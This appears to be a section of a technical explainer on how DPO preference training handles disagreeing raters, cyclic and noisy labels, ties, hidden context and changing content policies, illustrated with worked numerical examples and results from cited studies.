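In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on questions about global issues, using two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B. The chosen answers expressed each opinion as often as survey respondents in a given country held it. The rejected answers expressed randomly drawn opinions. During training, the margin grew on test pairs whose chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen answer expressed the least common one.

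Some of this is unavoidable, since swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of the margin. A margin of +2 for the majority's opinion is a margin of −2 for the minority's. How often each model expressed each opinion is more informative. For Pythia 2.8B, the table gives the distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's, where 0 means they are identical.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
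|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The SFT model was already fairly close to the surveys, and DPO moved it away, as the formula for the odds predicts. If the rejected opinions are spread evenly, the odds that one opinion beats another equal the ratio of their shares in the survey. A model that starts with the survey's shares then ends with each share raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled so that they sum to 1. At β = 0.1, that power is 11. On one question, 56% of people thought the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change, and 24% a "somewhat bad job". Full training would increase the ratio between these opinions from 2.3 to about 11,000.

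Yao and colleagues' remedy is Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). The model first generates an opinion, with probabilities trained to match the survey, and then writes an answer that expresses it. DPO compares answers only after the opinion is fixed, so comparisons from people with different opinions no longer push the same margin in opposite directions. The method requires data on which opinion each answer expresses and how common each opinion should be, which most preference datasets don't record. It also requires a separate model for each group. A model that reproduces a population's range of views is useful for simulating a survey, but it isn't what people want from an assistant when one of the views is false.

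### Cycles

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. DPO has the same limitation because its implicit reward also gives each answer a single score.

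If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the loss is lowest when all three margins are zero. DPO then leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, as if the raters had no preferences. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons between A and B as between either of the other pairs, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 0.13 above C's and C's is 0.13 above B's. At β = 0.1, the extra comparisons between A and B therefore multiply the odds of A against C by nearly 4, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

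*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes general preference models, which can represent a cycle because they score two answers jointly instead of one at a time. A cycle has no best answer, though, so the developer still has to decide what the language model should write. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle between individual answers, but it can contain one between kinds of answer. This happens if brief answers tend to beat friendly ones, friendly ones beat thorough ones, and thorough ones beat brief ones.

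### When the model can't fit consistent labels

Comparison counts can also decide the outcome when the labels don't contradict each other, as in the three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues. Their toy model gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is the only adjustable number. A's margin over B is therefore always twice A's margin over C, and B's margin over C is always the negative of A's margin over C, so no value of θ matches the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. The table gives the margins with the lowest loss for two sets of comparison counts.

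| Comparison | True margin | Equal counts | Ten times as many A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | −0.85 | +0.80 |
| B over C | +2 | +0.43 | −0.40 |
| A over C | +1 | −0.43 | +0.40 |

When all three pairs are compared equally often, DPO correctly ranks B, the best answer, first. When A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, it ranks B last. It starts ranking A above B when A and C are compared about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. More data doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels and perfect training. If comparisons between A and B dominate instead, DPO ranks those two correctly.

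Real language models have billions of adjustable weights, so they are far less constrained than this, but they also have far more answers to rank, and different pairs still pull the same weights in opposite directions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning strategy that loses to the best strategy in one pair and beats a poor one in another. The labels are consistent, and a model that could score each strategy separately would place this one in the middle. During training, though, one pair lowers the strategy's probability and the other raises it.

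### How a surface feature becomes the rule

Shared weights also matter when two teams label similar pairs by different standards. Suppose both teams compare brief answers with detailed ones, and each labels half the pairs. One team has instructions to reward brevity and picks the brief answer 90% of the time, while the other has instructions to reward completeness and picks the brief answer 10% of the time. If the prompts don't show which team labelled them, half of the labels favour brief answers, the best margin is zero, and the loss stays at 0.69.

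Now suppose that the first team's prompts came from a phone app, and 80% of them have no capital letters, compared with 20% of the second team's. Among prompts without capitals, the brief answer wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of comparisons. Among the other prompts it wins 26%. The model can lower its loss to 0.57 by writing briefly when the user doesn't use capitals and at length when the user does. At β = 0.1, full training would multiply the odds of a brief answer by about 35,000 for one kind of prompt and divide them by as much for the other. Neither team asked for this rule. Different content policies can cause the same sort of conflict, with the model learning to refuse or comply according to some accident of wording.

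Capital letters help predict the labels because the two teams' preferences conflict. If both teams had preferred brief answers equally often, the capitals would not have helped, and nothing in the data would have led DPO to give them weight.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table gives the share of disputed pairs with each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

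| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A request to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give gold or silver | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of a nonsense poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
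| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing a government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Replies to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement about errors is the easiest to resolve. One rater missed a mistake, or thought it less serious than another rater did, and a more careful check could show which label to keep. Disagreement from other causes mostly provides information that a single label doesn't. Each label may be right for one reading of an unclear task, or for readers with different levels of technical knowledge. Deleting the minority's labels in these cases discards evidence that the best answer depends on something the prompt left out.

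The taxonomy probably understates rater error, however, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, which doesn't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. If the two answers happened to differ in length, a careless label would look like a difference of taste. Disagreements about length are also hard to classify, because some raters may want more detail while others favour long answers without reading them closely. The taxonomy is based on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. The researchers used 50 more from each to test whether they agreed on the causes, and their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

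People may disagree about the pairs in a dataset even if its labels never contradict each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). If a developer uses one LLM judge to label each pair once, none of this disagreement will appear in the data.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

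Random errors do less systematic damage than the conflicts above because they don't depend on the content of the answers. If raters mislabel a fraction ε of pairs at random, a true share p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is closer to one half but on the same side of it. With ε = 0.1, a 90% preference looks like 82%, and the best margin falls from 2.2 to 1.5. DPO would still learn the right order with enough labels, but with limited data it can fit the errors. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO was highly sensitive when researchers reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset.

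Two modified losses assume that the error rate ε is known and the same for every pair. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes in a small amount of the opposite label:

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the opposite label instead:

( (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

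They prove that this loss, averaged over the random errors, equals the loss on the correct labels. The two methods move the margin in opposite directions. For a pair with 70% of labels favouring A, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the best margins are as follows.

| Loss | Share for A that the loss acts on | Margin | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| cDPO | 0.66 | 0.66 | 760 |
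| rDPO | 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,000 |

If a tenth of the labels really are random errors, rDPO's 75% is the true share. But if the 30% who chose B meant it, rDPO exaggerates the majority's lead. cDPO shrinks that lead in both cases. For a pair with one label, it also caps the margin at ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 here, which prevents the unlimited growth that Fisch and colleagues describe. The cap also applies to preferences that every rater shares. By contrast, rDPO's gradient weight is always ε/(1 − 2ε) higher than DPO's, or 0.125 here, so it keeps increasing the margin however well the model already fits the pair.

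The correction in rDPO also requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the error rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, after reversing 40% of the labels. Clean labels gave an average reward of 0.99. With the reversed labels, rDPO also reached 0.99, while DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The task was easy, and the errors were the kind that rDPO assumes. In *CompassDPO*'s tests, cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but both still performed noticeably worse at higher error rates.

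Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong instead of applying one error rate to all of them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including one that treats wrong labels as rare outliers and another that looks for them using the difference in perplexity between the two answers. If raters prefer familiar text, a perplexity check could wrongly flag a deliberate choice of the less predictable answer as an error.

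After an initial period of ordinary DPO, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares the model's margin on each pair with a running average. It treats a high margin as evidence that the label is correct, a low margin as evidence that it was reversed, and a margin near the average as evidence of a tie. The loss for the pair is then a weighted mixture of DPO with the given label, DPO with the reversed label, and a penalty on large margins in either direction.

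One test used PLC-DPO and rDPO to train 1.5-billion-parameter models on data with 30% of the labels reversed, then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean data. PLC-DPO won 61.9% of the time and rDPO 26.9%. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure could be off by about 10 points, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. A reward model judged the answers, so its biases could have affected the results. rDPO did better across a wider set of 57 comparisons, averaging 55.5%, second to PLC-DPO's 60.5%.

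PLC-DPO's weakness is that it can mistake a sincere minority label for an error. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, minority opinions had negative margins that kept falling. PLC-DPO would often treat such labels as reversed, and its loss would then use them to push the model toward the majority. The method also doesn't identify disputed pairs well. On MultiPref, the average weight for a tie was 0.081 when raters were unanimous and 0.090 when they disagreed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the model's early mistakes may reinforce themselves, which is partly why they added the initial period of ordinary DPO.

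### Ties as a third label

Developers usually discard pairs in which neither answer is clearly better, because DPO has no label for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping them. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered translation quality, and a similar test on summaries had the same result.

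They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models of comparison that allow for ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, an answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(m − α)
P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

With α = ln 3, two equal answers tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls the margin toward zero, whether it is positive or negative. The Davidson model has a different formula but a similar effect. With either formula, training on clear and tied pairs together gave about the same quality as DPO on clear pairs alone, and kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

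The variants also made the model better at recognising ties but less accurate on clear preferences. At β = 0.1, the Rao–Kupper variant correctly identified 72% of held-out tied pairs, compared with 33% for DPO trained only on clear pairs. It correctly identified 75% of the clear pairs, compared with 87% for DPO.

A tie label doesn't show whether raters were indifferent or disagreed. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters found one answer significantly better while others found the other significantly better. If they split evenly and a developer records a tie, the pair looks the same as one on which nobody had a preference. In both cases the best margin is zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write one answer as the other, the trained model will be too, even when half the raters found that answer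 significantly worse.

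## Why can a label be right under one policy and wrong under another?

Two contradictory labels can both be correct if the raters had different situations in mind. Suppose two raters compare the same two answers to the prompt "I'm revising painkillers. What is the most ibuprofen an adult can take in a day?" One answer states the maximum dose, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The first is better in a reference tool for hospital staff, because a trainee nurse needs the figure. The second is better if the app is for teenagers and its content policy forbids giving doses of medicines.

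A label is therefore a function of four things:

label = f(x, y₁, y₂, c)

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and c is the context. The context includes the content policy, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the assistant), the audience and the date. A context-bound label holds only for the c under which the rater gave it.

Some labels barely depend on context, such as one marking the correct answer to a sum. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, suggest these may be the minority. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where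 the user lives.

Raters who aren't told the context assume one. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

### What DPO learns when the context is missing

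A standard preference pair contains x, y₁ and y₂ but not c. Suppose that 60% of the labels on the ibuprofen pair come from the hospital tool, where 95% of them favour the dose, and 40% come from the teenagers' app, where only 10% do. In the pooled data, the share favouring the dose is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%

The table applies the odds formula for opposite labels to a reference model that is equally likely to write either answer. It shows how often the fully trained model would give the dose.

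| Labels used | Share favouring the dose | Dose given, β = 0.5 | Dose given, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool only | 95% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| Teenagers' app only | 10% | 1.2% | nearly 0% |
| Both, without context | 61% | 71% | 99% |

With the pooled labels and β = 0.1, nearly every teenager who asks gets the dose, although 90% of the labels for their app were against it. The outcome also depends on how many labels each team contributed. If the hospital's share fell below 47%, most of the pooled labels would be for the referral, and nurses would get referrals too.

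With the context in the prompt, the lowest possible loss on these labels is 0.25. Without it, the lowest is 0.67, unless something else in the prompt reveals the context. Training therefore rewards the model for using any such clue, like the missing capital letters in the earlier example. A nurse who leaves out capitals while typing in a hurry might then get the answer meant for teenagers.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

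Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but is not an input to the model. The content policy is one example, and others are the rater's identity, the day of the week or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on labels pooled over hidden contexts ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common. The Borda count is a score from voting theory that is equivalent here to an answer's average probability of beating the others. The theorem is about reward models, but it also applies to the implicit rewards in DPO if the model can fit each answer separately, because the loss is the same.

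A drawback of the Borda count is that adding a third answer can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose the dataset also contains a bare refusal ("I can't help with that"). The hospital's raters prefer the dose to the referral and the referral to the refusal. The app's raters prefer the referral to the refusal and the refusal to the dose. If 60% of the labels come from the hospital and every rater follows the rules, the win rates are as follows.

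| Answer | Against the dose | Against the referral | Against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Referral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bare refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The referral now has the highest implicit reward, although 60% of raters prefer the dose. At the lowest loss, its reward is 0.31 above the dose's, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the referral over the dose by about 20. Without the refusals in the data, DPO would have multiplied the odds of the dose over the referral by 58. Adding an answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two gets the higher implicit reward.

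Pooled labels also lose the strength of preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of usefulness from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average but wins only 20% of comparisons.

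Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, even in unlimited numbers, do not generally contain enough information for any algorithm to rank answers by their average usefulness over hidden contexts. They also show that the learned ranking does match average usefulness if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. A rater's passing inattention may meet this condition, but a content policy does not, because it systematically favours some answers over others.

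Researchers tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where annotators labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A model trained on both halves gets no input showing which instruction the annotator was given. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then used all three to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

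| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves was a compromise that neither group of annotators had asked for. It preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness labels.

Distributional preference learning, the method in the paper's title, can detect hidden context. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

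P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters in different contexts disagree about an answer, training widens its distribution. A statistic called r² then measures the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. But a single value is hard to interpret. Another version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.41 for the mixture, so a low r² is informative only next to a comparable dataset with one known context.

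Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution can also make a reward model more cautious. With this method, the second version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases instead of 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Standard DPO can't do this because it gives each answer only one implicit reward.

### Can a model use the context when it has it?

Pitis and colleagues propose supplying the context explicitly. They divide the error in a predicted preference into two parts. Write Δ_c for the true difference in usefulness between two answers in context c, Δ̂_c for the model's estimate of it, and ĉ for the context that the model assumes. Then

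total error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term is the error that remains when the model has the right context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Stating the context removes the second term, but the size of the first still has to be determined.

To measure it, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preference reverses with the context. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The context is either a short criterion, such as attention to economic impact, or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition. Each answer wins in one of the two contexts, so a model that doesn't use the context is right only half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

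| Judge | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same, trained on reversal examples | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| People, 100 examples of each kind | 97 | 95 |

The scenarios were harder because the models had to infer what such a user would want. Training on reversal examples nearly closed the gap. It also raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate dataset that uses system prompts as contexts.

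Another test suggests that the ordinary models relied partly on their usual preferences. The researchers added an instruction saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should agree with well under 50% of the original labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 30.9% and the retrained Mistral model with 29.3%, but Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, even the retrained model agreed with 51.8%.

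A model may be able to infer a missing context from a rater's other labels. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the examples as each user would. The retrained model agreed with 52.8% of these labels without a profile, 80.3% with the true profile, and 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's labels. Real raters are probably less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo imitating a user. All of these results concern models that judge answers, so they do not show that a DPO-trained assistant would write the right answer for each context.

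### When the content policy changes

Suppose the hospital tool's developer adopts the rule against giving doses and adds new labels without removing the old ones. Then 1,000 old labels in favour of the dose would cancel the first 1,000 new ones in favour of the referral.

Discarding the old labels avoids this conflict if the developer can find them. They are easy to find if each pair records the date and the content policy version. Otherwise the developer has to search by topic and may miss some. Discarding them also leaves no labels on doses, so the model's answers about doses will depend on the reference model and on what it generalises from other pairs.

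Relabelling keeps the prompts and answers, which may have been expensive to collect. If a new rule reverses an old one, relabelling can mean just flipping the affected labels, as Movva and colleagues did with unsafe preferences in LMArena. More complicated changes require a new judgment on each pair. Mu and colleagues point out that human relabelling is slow and costly, and that even stable rules are hard to convey to annotators.

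Relabelling with an LLM judge is cheaper than relabelling by hand. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabelled HH-RLHF automatically according to safety rules, and reward models trained on the new labels mostly beat those trained on the original human labels on RewardBench, a general benchmark. This suggests that the new labels fit common ideas of safety better, but it does not show that automatic relabelling can follow an unusual content policy.

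### LLM judges that keep their own idea of safety

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can apply a given definition of safety. They asked 13 models to classify requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition, then changed the definition. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The other was stricter throughout, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" counted as unsafe.

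On 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Under the original definition, the judges were about equally accurate whether or not they saw that definition, which suggests that they were already applying their own standard.

A general inability to follow instructions does not explain the result. When the researchers declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges classified the sports examples correctly. Several made errors on dangerous prompts unrelated to sport, where the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, misclassified 15% to 45%. The judges also did better when the researchers kept the same definitions but removed the idea of safety by calling the classes "1" and "2". They then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still too few.

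A relabelled dataset can be mostly correct and still train a model to follow the old content policy. Suppose a new policy should reverse 15% of the labels and the judge reverses only 5%, all of them correctly. The dataset is then 90% correct, but two thirds of the pairs affected by the change still have the old label. If the affected pairs are all alike, DPO at β = 0.1 will multiply the odds in favour of the old behaviour by about 1,000.

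The judges in the test, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and they mostly classified single requests rather than comparing pairs of answers, so the test does not establish how badly relabelling would go. How well a judge adapted was unrelated to its accuracy, so the usual check of agreement with human labels would not reveal poor adaptation. A developer would have to test the judge on cases where the new content policy requires a different verdict from the old one.

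Labels may be more reliable when the labeler checks an example against one specific rule. For *BABELSAFE* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and wrote examples for each rule. Five LLMs then decided whether each example broke the one rule they were shown. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels. That is encouraging, but the researchers kept only examples on which at least four of the models agreed, and many of the rules may match what the models already considered unsafe.

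### Keeping the content policy in the prompt

Old labels can stay valid if the prompt states the content policy under which they were given. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, built a DPO dataset this way. Each example has a system prompt that lists the kinds of risky content an assistant may produce, so a game studio, for instance, can allow violence and a school can forbid it.

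They began with nearly 40,000 prompts and identified the risks in each, using eight categories such as violence and privacy violation. They paired each prompt with four sets of permissions. One allowed nothing, another allowed only some of the prompt's risks, another allowed all of them and more, and the last allowed some of them plus others the prompt didn't have. They used ten templates to turn these sets into system prompts. GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed generated the answers.

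To label the answers, an LLM judge listed the risks in each one and noted whether it addressed the request. A formula then added up penalties: a small one for each allowed risk, a medium one for not addressing the request and a large one for each forbidden risk. A violent scene is therefore preferred to a refusal unless the system prompt forbids violence, in which case the refusal is preferred. The judge never had to apply an unfamiliar content policy, which avoids some of the difficulty that Alloula and colleagues describe.

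The resulting 122,000 pairs were used first for SFT on the chosen answers and then for DPO. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages of answers. Both "helpful, allowed" and "helpful, forbidden" answers address the request, but the forbidden ones break the rules to do so. The new rules involve three kinds of risk held out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content).

| Training | Helpful, allowed | Helpful, forbidden | Helpful, allowed (new rules) | Helpful, forbidden (new rules) |
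|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules in the system prompt | 23.7 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| None, rules and five examples | 28.6 | 1.8 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| SFT | 47.5 | 17.2 | 40.4 | 15.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 52.0 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 8.0 |

Without training, the model usually refused or gave an unhelpful answer, whatever the rules allowed. SFT made it more helpful but also more likely to break the rules. DPO removed most of those violations and slightly increased the number of helpful answers. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn context-bound labels through DPO when the context is in the prompt, and that part of what it learns carries over to new rules.

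GPT-4o graded these answers, so its own safety standards could have affected the scores. In a separate test with 200 prompts, human graders rated 77% of answers as helpful and allowed, and 8% as helpful but forbidden. The model did worst on requests that it could only partly fulfil. Its average score on general benchmarks fell by 0.9 points.

Simply adding a content policy to the prompt of an existing model is less reliable. In November 2026 Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, with priorities such as answering directly or refusing risky requests. They used signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (d′) from its general reluctance to refuse (c). If H is the share of unsafe requests that it refuses and F the share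 of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. The system prompts changed c much more than d′. On average, c was 0.55 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusal. For a model with d′ = 2.4, this change raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The system prompts in this study were general priorities, so a detailed content policy might work better. Still, fewer violations after a change of system prompt may only mean that the model refuses more of everything.

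Other recent methods try to avoid both new preference pairs and long prompts. *PolicyAlign* (2026) puts the content policy in a teacher model's prompt and trains a student model to give similar answers without the policy in its own prompt. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a separate network to generate a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for any chosen subset of rules. When the rules change, the network generates another adapter, and the assistant doesn't have to be retrained.

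### Pairs that flip when one rule changes

A model trained with the content policy in its prompt could still ignore the policy and learn whatever most of the labels favour. To prevent this, a developer can include the same request and answers twice, with one policy rule changed and the label reversed in the second copy. If the model ignores the rule, its average loss on the two copies can't fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing.

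Another advantage of these pairs follows from the log-linear model. Each answer wins once and loses once, so the average difference between winners and losers is zero for every feature of the answers, such as length, bullet points or familiar wording. No such feature predicts the label unless the model combines it with the rule. The model could still use the wording of the rule as a shortcut, so the rules need varied phrasing.

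*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. For each real conversation, it writes a stricter and a more lenient description of the same safety category. Only these descriptions are synthetic.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) used such "policy counterfactuals" to train safety classifiers for AI agents. Given a set of rules and a record of what an agent did, the classifier has to list the rules the agent broke. Some training examples keep the record and change a permission, condition or exception, while others keep the rules and change the agent's behaviour. Further examples reorder or renumber the rules without changing the right answer, so the classifier cannot rely on a rule's position.

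On 1,000 test examples built in the same way as the training data, the 8-billion-parameter classifier correctly judged whether the agent had broken any rule in 89.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 58.9% for the classifier before this training. On an outside benchmark, it was right in 76.8% of cases, behind GPT-5.2 (83.1%) and an earlier specialised classifier (80.1%). Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much these contributed. They trained the classifiers with supervised learning and reinforcement learning, so the results are not evidence about DPO.

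### Computing labels from recorded attributes

If a dataset records why each answer won, a developer can change the rules and recompute the labels. Mu and colleagues took a step towards this with Rule-Based Rewards. They split a content policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", because LLMs judge such statements more accurately than they apply a long policy. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

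The choice of grader matters a great deal, because average accuracy on the statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The trained assistant scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. Mu and colleagues added the reward directly to reinforcement learning, partly because turning the rules into preference labels first could lose detail. Their results therefore do not show how well DPO would work with labels from such rules.

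*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) applied a similar idea to DPO. In its method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, an LLM (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) first records attributes of each prompt and answer. The prompt attributes are its topic, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for step-by-step instructions. The answer attributes are whether it refuses, gives substantive information, includes warnings or points to sources of help.

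Eight fixed rules use the attributes to give each answer one of five ranked verdicts: helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) or harmful compliance (0). The answer with the higher-ranked verdict is chosen. If the ranks are equal, or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label. All answers to a prompt share the same description of that prompt, so a label can't result from reading the prompt in two ways.

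Take the ibuprofen question again. Suppose the LLM records the topic as "chemistry and biology", which the rules treat as sensitive, and the framing as educational, with no request for a method or steps. Two of the eight rules then apply:

- R7: if the topic is sensitive, the framing is educational, historical or fictional, and the user asks for neither a method nor steps, a substantive answer is helpful compliance.
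- R2: under the same conditions, a refusal is an unjustified refusal.

The dose gets rank 4 and the referral, which counts as a refusal, gets rank 1. For the teenagers' app, the verdict in R7 changes to harmful compliance, so the dose falls to rank 0 and the referral becomes the preferred response. The table shows this change and two errors that the LLM could make under the original rules.

| Change | Dose | Referral | Chosen answer |
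|---|---|---|---|
| None | R7, helpful compliance (4) | R2, unjustified refusal (1) | Dose |
| R7 now gives harmful compliance | R7, harmful compliance (0) | R2, unjustified refusal (1) | Referral |
| LLM wrongly records a request for steps | R5, harmful compliance (0) | R3, justified refusal (3) | Referral |
| LLM misses the educational framing | No rule applies | No rule applies | None |

The second row needs no new judgment from an LLM, so an LLM's safety standards can't affect the change. But the new rule is too broad. R7 covers every sensitive topic, so the rule would also penalise a good answer to a student's question about the history of a war. Restricting the rule to medicines would require an attribute that the dataset doesn't store, so an LLM would have to go through all the prompts again.

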